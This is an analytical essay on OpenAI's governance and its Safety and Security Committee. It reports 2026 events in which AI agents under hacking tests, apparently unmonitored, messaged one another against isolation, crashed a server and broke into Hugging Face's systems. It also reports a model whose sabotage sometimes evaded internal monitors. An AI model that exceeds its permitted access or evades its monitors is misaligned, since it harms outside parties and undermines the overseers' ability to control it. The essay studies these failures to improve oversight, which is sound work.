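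But the directors also failed to use information they already had. By the end of November 2022, they knew that a major product could be launched without their knowledge. They could have made advance notice of releases a firm rule, asked for every DSB file or hired an adviser, as Enron's directors could have done about the partnerships. The friendly majority that Sutskever described may have made such steps difficult. If so, the board also lacked the votes to demand information, which a better briefing would not have changed.

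The reversal in November 2023 is harder to blame on missing information. The directors believed they knew enough to act, and nothing in the testimony suggests new facts about Altman changed their minds over the next four days. They gave way because employees, executives and Microsoft would not accept the decision. Toner and McCauley drew a similar lesson in The Economist, arguing that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

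But the two problems were connected. Unchecked screenshots from a colleague who did not want to speak publicly were a poor basis for persuading 750 people. With a verified account of what Altman had said and what the DSB's files showed, the directors could have explained themselves to staff and perhaps kept Murati's support. Many employees would still have wanted Altman back because they hoped to sell their shares. A proper inquiry might also have led to a milder decision, since the new board still concluded that Altman should stay after WilmerHale had read 30,000 documents.

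The old board's defeat is therefore better evidence about dismissing a chief executive than about vetoing a release or a change to safety rules. If the directors had learned of the India test in time and insisted that no further model be released without a DSB file, few employees would have had much reason to threaten to resign. The directors might have met more of the resistance they faced in November if their refusal had delayed an important product, especially if they could not explain what was wrong with the product.

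## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee since 2024

In May 2024, six months after Altman's return, OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Bret Taylor chaired the original committee, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony) and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). The other five members were employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. Altman and people who worked for him therefore held six of the nine seats. The SSC could only make recommendations to the full board, and it began with a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards.

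After that review, the board rebuilt the committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described the new SSC as an independent oversight committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Altman left, while D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June, stayed. Together with the full board, the SSC could now delay a release.

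The change made the SSC more independent of management but removed the members who knew the most about the models. A head of security on the committee could have corrected Altman in front of the other directors, though he might have hesitated to contradict his boss. The new SSC relied on briefings from company leadership and on "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. OpenAI did not say who would choose those representatives.

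### What the attorneys general secured

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who represent the public's interest in charities, agreed not to object to the change in return for commitments, several of which concern the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

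Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the SSC can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. The company must also give the SSC "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. When directors decide such matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The SSC oversees the company's safety "processes and practices", so if the approval right is read broadly, OpenAI would need the SSC's consent for changes to the safety framework as well as for releases.

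Kolter, who chairs the SSC, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever the company regularly shares with its directors, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. These rights do not entitle him to hear about an incident that executives never report to those directors.

The clause on resources is potentially more useful. The company must provide, free of charge, the staff and services the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, including access to advanced research, models and tools. If they disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists access to the company's employees among the commitments. So the nonprofit's board could apparently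 insist that engineers examine a model or review incident records for the SSC.

But engineers on loan would not be the SSC's own staff if the company still controlled their pay and promotions. The clause also does not protect an employee who takes a concern to the SSC. Almost everyone on the board that would have to insist also sits on the company's board.

OpenAI has not published the three documents that would show how far these rights go, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a compliance report by members of two advocacy groups that had criticised the restructuring. The documents are the contract that grants the approval right, the services agreement and the September 2024 board resolution that defines the SSC's authority. OpenAI has also not explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. The California agreement describes the approval right as "consistent with current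 practice", so its meaning depends on a practice that outsiders cannot see. The California Attorney General was to receive the contract, so at least one regulator can check it.

### Delays and requests for data

Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers the SSC already had. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

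Six months later, on 12 May 2026, Kolter answered a similar question under oath in *Musk v. Altman*. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said the SSC had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said there had been no pushback.

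This is a much better record than that of the old board, which did not know that ChatGPT was about to launch. But the transcript leaves out which models the SSC delayed, for how long and why, and the total number of reviews is not public. The absence of pushback may mean that management accepts the SSC's authority, or that the SSC has never asked for a delay that would have cost the company much. Kolter had some reason to present the committee as effective, since OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its mission.

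The requests for data may be more important than the two formal delays. If a model cannot launch until the SSC finishes its review, and the SSC will not finish without certain test results, the launch has to wait even though nobody has voted against it. Members can therefore delay a launch by noticing that something is missing, even if they could not show that the model is dangerous. Executives will also find a request for safety data harder to resist than a refusal, because they would have to explain why they did not want to supply it.

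Such requests can also change what management prepares next time. Suppose a test takes two weeks and every week of delay costs Larkfield $10 million. If the committee asks for the test when everything else is ready, Larkfield loses $20 million. Executives who expect the request will run the test earlier, alongside other work, and lose very little.

The committee's power to delay a launch is only useful if the committee knows which data to request, and management may still produce that data. The power also depends on there being a launch date. Internal tests can run for months without anyone's approval, and the committee cannot delay tests it has not heard about.

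### What employees noticed before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems and copied several of its private code repositories. The table is based on the account by Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's own reports, press coverage and an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's employees knew or did |
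| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | AI agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages | A team noticed as early as May but did not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Agents behaved suspiciously | Responders linked the activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server | The company patched the server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
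| A weekend in July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Nobody realised for about a week that OpenAI's models were responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which it had reported to law enforcement | OpenAI identified its own models as the cause only after this |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its models' role | It said that the SSC would oversee its investigation |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood published theirs | |

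One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while." OpenAI also acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests.

It is not publicly known when anyone first told the SSC about any of this. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard of the earlier failures before the attack. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it had published in May, describes how staff should assess a safety incident, notify "appropriate internal teams" and report to the authorities where the law requires it. That procedure does not mention the SSC, though OpenAI's unpublished incident plan may.

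Management had not recognised the danger before the attack, so it does not seem to have hidden it from the directors. Even a frank briefing in late June would probably have described a contained problem. A direct channel from employees might not have helped much either, because those who saw the first messages did not think they were important. Someone who had access to the incident records and no part in running the tests would have had a better chance of noticing the danger. By 7 July, those records could have shown agents in contact with one another, suspicious activity and a crashed server, and a reader who connected them might have asked why the tests were starting again. The connection is easier to see afterwards, and an auditor with hundreds of other incidents to read could also have missed it.

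The SSC's best-known power applies to releases, and OpenAI was not releasing anything. Its authority to require safety measures is broader. Because the SSC oversees development as well as deployment, it could arguably have ordered the tests to stop, but only if it knew about them.

OpenAI reasonably had the SSC oversee the investigation, but a full inquiry would also cover what the SSC itself had known and done. METR and Redwood were independent, but they studied the agents' behaviour rather than the board's oversight. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by 10 September, according to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a user's post on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

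### Two safety frameworks side by side

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, 16 days after the agents began exchanging messages. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. The texts of the two frameworks only partly support that description.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
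| --- | --- | --- |
| Developing a model at the critical level | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI may approve further development if the remaining risk is acceptable; no explicit rule to halt |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Models used only inside the company | Covers agents that substantially extend what AI can do | Covers some cases, where a model might evade oversight |
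| Harm serious enough to count | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Adds nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and loss of control |

The newer framework is weaker in the first three rows and broader in the fourth. The fifth is mixed, because the newer framework treats self-improvement as part of loss of control and describes most of its rules on that subject as exploratory. Even the older framework's promise of outside testing depended on OpenAI's own judgement.

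The Preparedness Framework stayed in force alongside the new framework, so the change was not strictly a loosening. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Critics are more worried about enforcement. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the framework it publishes under state law, which for OpenAI is the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI might face no such fine for breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, so it could stop keeping that promise without revising the document.

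No public record shows whether the SSC approved the new framework. In 2024 OpenAI said that the committee would approve an integrated safety framework, but neither framework published since clearly requires the SSC's consent to changes. The unpublished contract may still give the SSC a veto over all of them.

The directors could have found most of the differences in the table by reading the two documents together, without help from management. They would have found it much harder to judge whether partial coverage of internal models was dangerous, because the best evidence was still building up in OpenAI's own test systems, and the staff who had seen some of it did not recognise what it meant. If the SSC had asked for every unexplained event involving internal models that month, it might have heard about the messages. A briefing on 28 May could not have covered the break-in, which happened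 weeks later.

### Astra and the unfinished rewrite

The Preparedness Framework set no detailed safeguards for models at the critical level. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Astra reached it before any update.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking. News that the company was rewriting its safety rules came on 18 August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the critical threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It launched Astra on 3 September. Early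 that month, Not For Private Gain noted that the published framework was still the April 2025 version.

It is debatable whether this broke OpenAI's rules. The framework required a halt only "until we have specified" safeguards that would meet a critical standard. OpenAI paused some training, strengthened its protections and described them in public, so it could argue that it had specified them. The critics reply that the company improvised them, although the framework had promised standards set in advance. Either way, management decided how to apply the rule without changing its text, so a right to approve changes to the text would not have given the SSC a say in that decision.

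凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had the final say on new models, including Astra, but neither of OpenAI's two posts on the release mentions the committee. The SSC would have faced a difficult decision. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised limits, but its written reasoning was harder to monitor. When testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, the company's internal monitors sometimes failed to detect it. How much this should count against a release depends on how heavily the other safeguards rely on those monitors, and the company's own researchers know most about that.

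OpenAI has kept adding to its rules since then. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that rewards a model for good results. The company was working on a framework to codify this. If it does, the SSC could demand that documentation during development, much as it can demand reports before a release. OpenAI does not appear to have published the finished rewrite of the Preparedness Framework by early December.

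### Who works for the committee

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. All SSC members are part-time. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, apparently for grant-making and general operations, and it still had no chief executive in early September. OpenAI may have lent the SSC staff under the unpublished services agreement, so the critics' finding does not prove that the committee has none.

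At the trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, and he indicated that it did not. He said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The critics took his testimony as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not think of the nonprofit as an overseer.

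That may be too much to infer from an answer about research. A company can sensibly do its own safety research while a few people at the nonprofit check the results. But if Taylor meant that the company alone ensures safety, his answer is hard to reconcile with the agreements, which let a committee of the nonprofit overrule the company.

OpenAI says publicly that safety specialists work within the company and that the SSC oversees them through briefings and regular contact. This arrangement requires the specialists to give the SSC complete information. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied this to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), saying that it had separate research leaders for hacking, biological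 and chemical risks, and self-improvement, all of whom report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks. Specialists who work closely with the models may give the SSC better answers on each subject. But the breach at Hugging Face began with signs that no one had connected, and a committee without staff depends on Jain or other executives to connect such signs. The outside assessors now working inside the company, announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, may help, though they are not SSC staff.

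Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Ten months later, he and four others signed the critics' report.

Employees may still see the SSC as a place to take their concerns. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) addressed its protest to the SSC first.

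### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's release, Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He had earlier worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models. He left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether AI models might threaten the people who make them.

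Christiano (2026) did not present his appointment as an endorsement of OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His subjective estimate of that risk was 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He thought outsiders should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

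The old board had tried and failed to appoint an expert in AI safety. Christiano can read a technical report and see which test is missing, so the SSC can make more valuable requests for data. Researchers may also find it easier to talk to someone who has done their job. But the reports will still come from the company unless the SSC obtains its own access, and he did not mention staff, a budget or new inspection rights in his statement.

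Christiano's appointment may also fulfil another part of the agreements, which gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. Until September, Kolter was the only one. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards, and both run companies that are customers of OpenAI. Christiano announced only a seat on the nonprofit's board. If he stays off the company's board, he meets the Delaware version of the requirement. He may not meet the California version, which requires a "current" director, because that could mean someone already on the board in October 2025.

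The company must also report publicly on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the SSC had heard about the summer's incidents, how it had used its powers, and what money and staff it had. The agreement with the California Attorney General does not require the report to cover the SSC, so OpenAI could comply without answering any of the critics' questions. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the report, or whether the SSC has gained staff or new powers since Christiano joined.

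## The dismissed OpenAI researchers and the channel from staff to directors

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. The SSC has no known staff of its own, so it needs people like these three to tell it what management's briefings leave out. What other employees conclude from the case could therefore affect how much the committee learns.

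All three worked on subjects the SSC oversees. Korbak studied monitorability, or how far people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. He was also METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni also took part in that investigation and worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough.

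### The charges and the replies

On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a design that made its reasoning harder for humans to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. That month, OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at METR's partner Redwood Research, reportedly using disappearing messages.

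The table sets the charges against the replies. The reasons in the first three rows are what the researchers say OpenAI told them.

| Charge | OpenAI's side | The researchers' side | Still unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak's contact with METR | It no longer trusted him because of how he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing | What he shared, and whether a rule forbade it |
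| Balesni's contact with outside safety groups | He spoke to them too much | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and discussed the work with board members | Which board members knew, and what they thought |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | She accessed the inbox | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes | Whether OpenAI disputes any of this |
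| Signal chats with Greenblatt | Security staff reportedly suspected the three of passing on model designs | They shared no confidential information with outsiders | What the deleted messages said |
| Leak to The Information | It reportedly began the investigation to find the source | None of them was the source | Who the source was |
| A "board-level memo" | No public charge, only a rumour among staff | OpenAI never raised it with them, and the rumour rests on a mistaken assumption | What the memo said and who shared it |

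OpenAI's public charge is broader than these reasons. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). But when TechCrunch asked which policies they had violated, OpenAI did not directly answer (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him his reason only verbally and without details.

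A company may have good reason to keep such details private, since describing a leaked secret can spread it further. OpenAI also had cause to worry about security, because one of its engineers had been arrested a few weeks earlier on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". All three had posted in September about safety or about slowing AI development, and the timing gives his view some support. But Korbak and colleagues wrote that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July petition for tools to pace AI development. OpenAI evidently did not dismiss most of them, so speaking out is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Contact with outsiders, whether improper or merely unwelcome,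 fits the known facts better.

The evidence of fear among staff comes mainly from the dismissed researchers, who had been in touch with former colleagues but had an interest in making this claim. The claim is still plausible. Employees who can't find out what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conduct is safe, so even a justified dismissal may discourage them from raising concerns if the company doesn't explain it.

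The SSC could reduce that fear without publishing secrets. Its members could read the investigation file in confidence, interview the three researchers, and say whether the researchers' safety work had contributed to their dismissal.

### Who replied

The committee does not appear to have replied in public, but management did. According to NPR, a research leader wrote in a memo to staff that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The recommendations were to go ahead with embedding outside auditors, keep models monitorable, and preserve open discussion with outside safety researchers under clear rules. The memo went out the day before the three posted their letter. Some members of the SSC may have answered privately, but the reply employees could see came from the company's management, although the complaint was addressed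 to the people who oversee it.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that the lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three dismissed researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They requested answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, but it is unclear whether OpenAI met that deadline.

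In the passage most important for the SSC, the lawmakers wrote, citing The New York Times, that two other employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The staff who saw the agents' first messages in May had not understood them, but these two employees had apparently identified the monitoring gap that let the problem grow.

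OpenAI later replayed the breach with its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The replay probably overstates how well the monitors work, because engineers who know what an attack looked like can build a monitor to catch it. It still suggests that the warning deserved a director's attention, though there is no public sign that any director received it.

### What a direct channel needs

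The two employees took their warning to people responsible for the launch schedule. A direct channel would have given them a known recipient outside management, such as a named member of the SSC or someone on the committee's own staff. Balesni did have contact with board members, but such informal contact favours employees who are senior or well connected. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, one of the three bodies the researchers wrote to.

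Employees also need explicit permission to give that recipient confidential material. Otherwise, a company can treat a report to its own directors as a breach of its confidentiality rules. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says something similar happened to him. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he received a formal warning after taking concerns about OpenAI's security to the board.

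OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner over a different document, which he had shared with three outside researchers and considered harmless. But he says the company told him he would only have received a warning if he had not written the security memo, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. If his account is right, he was dismissed rather than warned for a later offence because he had written to the directors.

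Protection from retaliation is hard to guarantee because a company can usually give another reason for dismissing someone who complained. Most people who handle sensitive information every day have broken some rule, and the company can cite that. A researcher with $2 million in unvested shares who sees a 5% chance of dismissal for writing to a director faces an expected loss of $100,000. One remedy would be to require the SSC to review the dismissal of anyone who has recently used the channel before it takes effect. The committee would need to see the evidence, and it should let the dismissal go ahead if the evidence supports the charge.

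The recipient should also be required to answer by a fixed date. The answer could be that the committee looked into the matter and disagrees. An employee who hears nothing can't tell whether a director read the report, and may then tell someone outside the company.

### Directors, evaluators and the press

Directors are entitled to a company's secrets, have a duty to protect them and can act on what they learn. An employee who sends directors a test result has therefore not leaked it. An outside evaluator such as METR may understand the result better, but it has a right to see only what its agreement with the company allows, and it cannot stop a release. A journalist's article can put public pressure on the company, but competitors and people who want to misuse its models can also learn from it.

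American law makes a similar distinction. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, wrote that Californian law protects employees who report wrongdoing to the government or inside their company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He withheld judgement on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three.

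The House Democrats called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", which fits neither side's account very well. The three say that talking to outsiders was part of their work and that they gave away nothing confidential. They do not claim to have revealed a hidden danger. Their dispute with OpenAI is largely about the limits of that work, and written rules on what staff may tell evaluators might have prevented some of it. Korbak could have used a protected route to the SSC to ask what he could tell METR, but the route alone would not have settled the question.

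### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, added section 1107.1 to the state's Labor Code. The section applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", a definition that leaves out contractors and probably most engineers.

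The developer may not punish these employees for reporting two kinds of problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The first is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The second is a violation of the law's rules for developers, such as a large company's failure to follow its own published framework.

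Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide an internal process for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report a monthly update on the investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it must not share a report with anyone accused in it.

If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps protect employees against pretexts like the one Balesni alleges.

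Korbak and Balesni would probably count as covered employees, and Wang may too. But the law would not protect anything they told METR or Greenblatt. It is less clear whether it would protect Balesni's talks with board members, because it does not name directors among the protected recipients. A court might accept that a director has authority over employees, but Balesni would still have to show that he reported a specific danger or a violation, and that the report contributed to his dismissal. None of the three has publicly said they used the anonymous process.

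The quarterly reports under SB 53 go to the developer's directors, so the law gives a consent body in a separate trust or parent nonprofit no right to see them. Zico Kolter, who sits only on the nonprofit's board, should still see the reports under OpenAI's agreement with California, but Paul Christiano has no publicly known right to see them. A trust such as Anthropic's would have to get the reports by agreement.

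The law, like Anthropic's process for reporting breaches, is poorly suited to disputes over a loosened safety rule. A company may lawfully weaken its framework, so a critic of the change would have to show a specific danger.

Quarterly reporting can be slow too. A warning about the agents' first messages in May might have reached OpenAI's directors only after the attack on Hugging Face in July.

### Leaks, factions and micromanagement

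Executives have reasonable objections to a direct channel. Each additional reader of a secret might leak it. Complaints may come mostly from the losing side of an internal argument, and The Wall Street Journal described the three researchers as having campaigned inside OpenAI to keep models' reasoning visible. If ten researchers out of a hundred oppose a project and only those ten write to the SSC, its members may think the whole team is alarmed. Directors may then start settling technical disputes that managers understand better. Executives could also react to the channel by telling fewer employees about sensitive work, which would leave employees with less to report.

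The SSC could deal with much of this by having its own staff receive the reports. They could check a claim against the records, ask other researchers for their views and get management's answer before a director reads it. OpenAI's directors had nobody to do this in 2023, when two executives brought them largely unchecked complaints about Altman. The committee could also limit itself to asking questions, requiring evidence and using its existing powers, leaving managers to instruct staff. Employees would still be unable to report what secretive executives had kept from them.

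An official channel might reduce leaks, since employees with a credible route inside the company have less reason to go outside it. It would also leave a record. OpenAI and the three researchers now disagree about private conversations, some of which may have been deleted. If an employee had sent the same concerns to the SSC through an official channel, the committee could check exactly what they had disclosed.

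## Outside assessors working inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire studies models' internal workings. These embedded assessors will work at OpenAI under access agreements but remain employed by their own organisations. They could give the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) information that management's briefings leave out, if the agreements let them see it and pass it on.

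OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent pre-release evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that testing a nearly finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders also need to see a company's monitoring and how it responds to incidents, because the danger depends on these as well as the model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees.

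### The pledge and the pilot

Sam Altman had already promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. He made the pledge on 12 September, after Anthropic pledged to give them employee-level access, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

Ten days later, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted assessors to judge whether the evidence in its safety cases holds up, whether teams follow the conditions in them, and whether training rewards deception. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

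The table shows what OpenAI and the assessors then announced. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through training.

| Assessor | Question | Time and team | Agreed access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Do models try to undermine their own safeguards, or those of their successors? | Four months, six people | At first, selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
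| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | Length and team size unclear | Model internals, which it will analyse with its own software |
| METR | Did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run? | Length and team size unclear | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and attempts to game a task? | Six weeks from early December, team size unclear | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally; their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |

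OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, of its monitoring.

This is much more access than outside testers usually get, but it is not what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside experts, responded to such criticism by saying that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

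Both descriptions can be true, because the assessors have deep access in a few places. That works for a question about one training run but is less useful to the SSC, because the early signs of the Hugging Face breach were spread across several teams. An assessor who saw only one team's records would probably not have connected them.

Unlike the other assessors, Goodfire produces findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but the SSC would be unwise to treat it as an audit.

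### What readers of the findings will learn

OpenAI controls much of what the assessors can examine. It selected the run that METR will study, though METR sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce may ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves individual Transluce employees and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

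Once the assessors have their findings, OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information. Apollo's terms allow this even for the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. That limit is useful, but readers of Apollo's reports may still get a conclusion they cannot check. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

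Transluce accepted a stricter rule for models that OpenAI uses only internally, which bars it from publishing any results about them. The public will therefore learn least about internal-only models, the kind that broke into Hugging Face.

Under a more unusual rule, Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the terms call an attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off during a training run, Apollo might establish this from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

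Such a rule is reasonable because an assessor could otherwise rely on unchecked second-hand claims, as Sutskever did in his 2023 memo to OpenAI's board. But the rule also lets OpenAI keep an embarrassing fact out of the report if employees know about it but no record shows it.

The assessors cannot talk freely to employees either. NPR reported that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with someone who approaches them and is not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Even so, a worried researcher cannot raise concerns confidentially with the SSC through an assessor, and few may want to try so soon after OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact.

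OpenAI's announcement also provides for a delay between the end of an assessment and publication, but its length is unclear. A delay gives engineers time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. It also means a report on a training run may come out after the company has built its next model on the result.

The assessors can, however, describe these restrictions in public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. This helps because, as in Milgrom's argument about sceptical buyers, readers can take OpenAI's refusal to share particular records into account only if they know about it.

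### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

Apollo used this right within three weeks. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He said the company was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decision while the two sides were still talking. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both statements.

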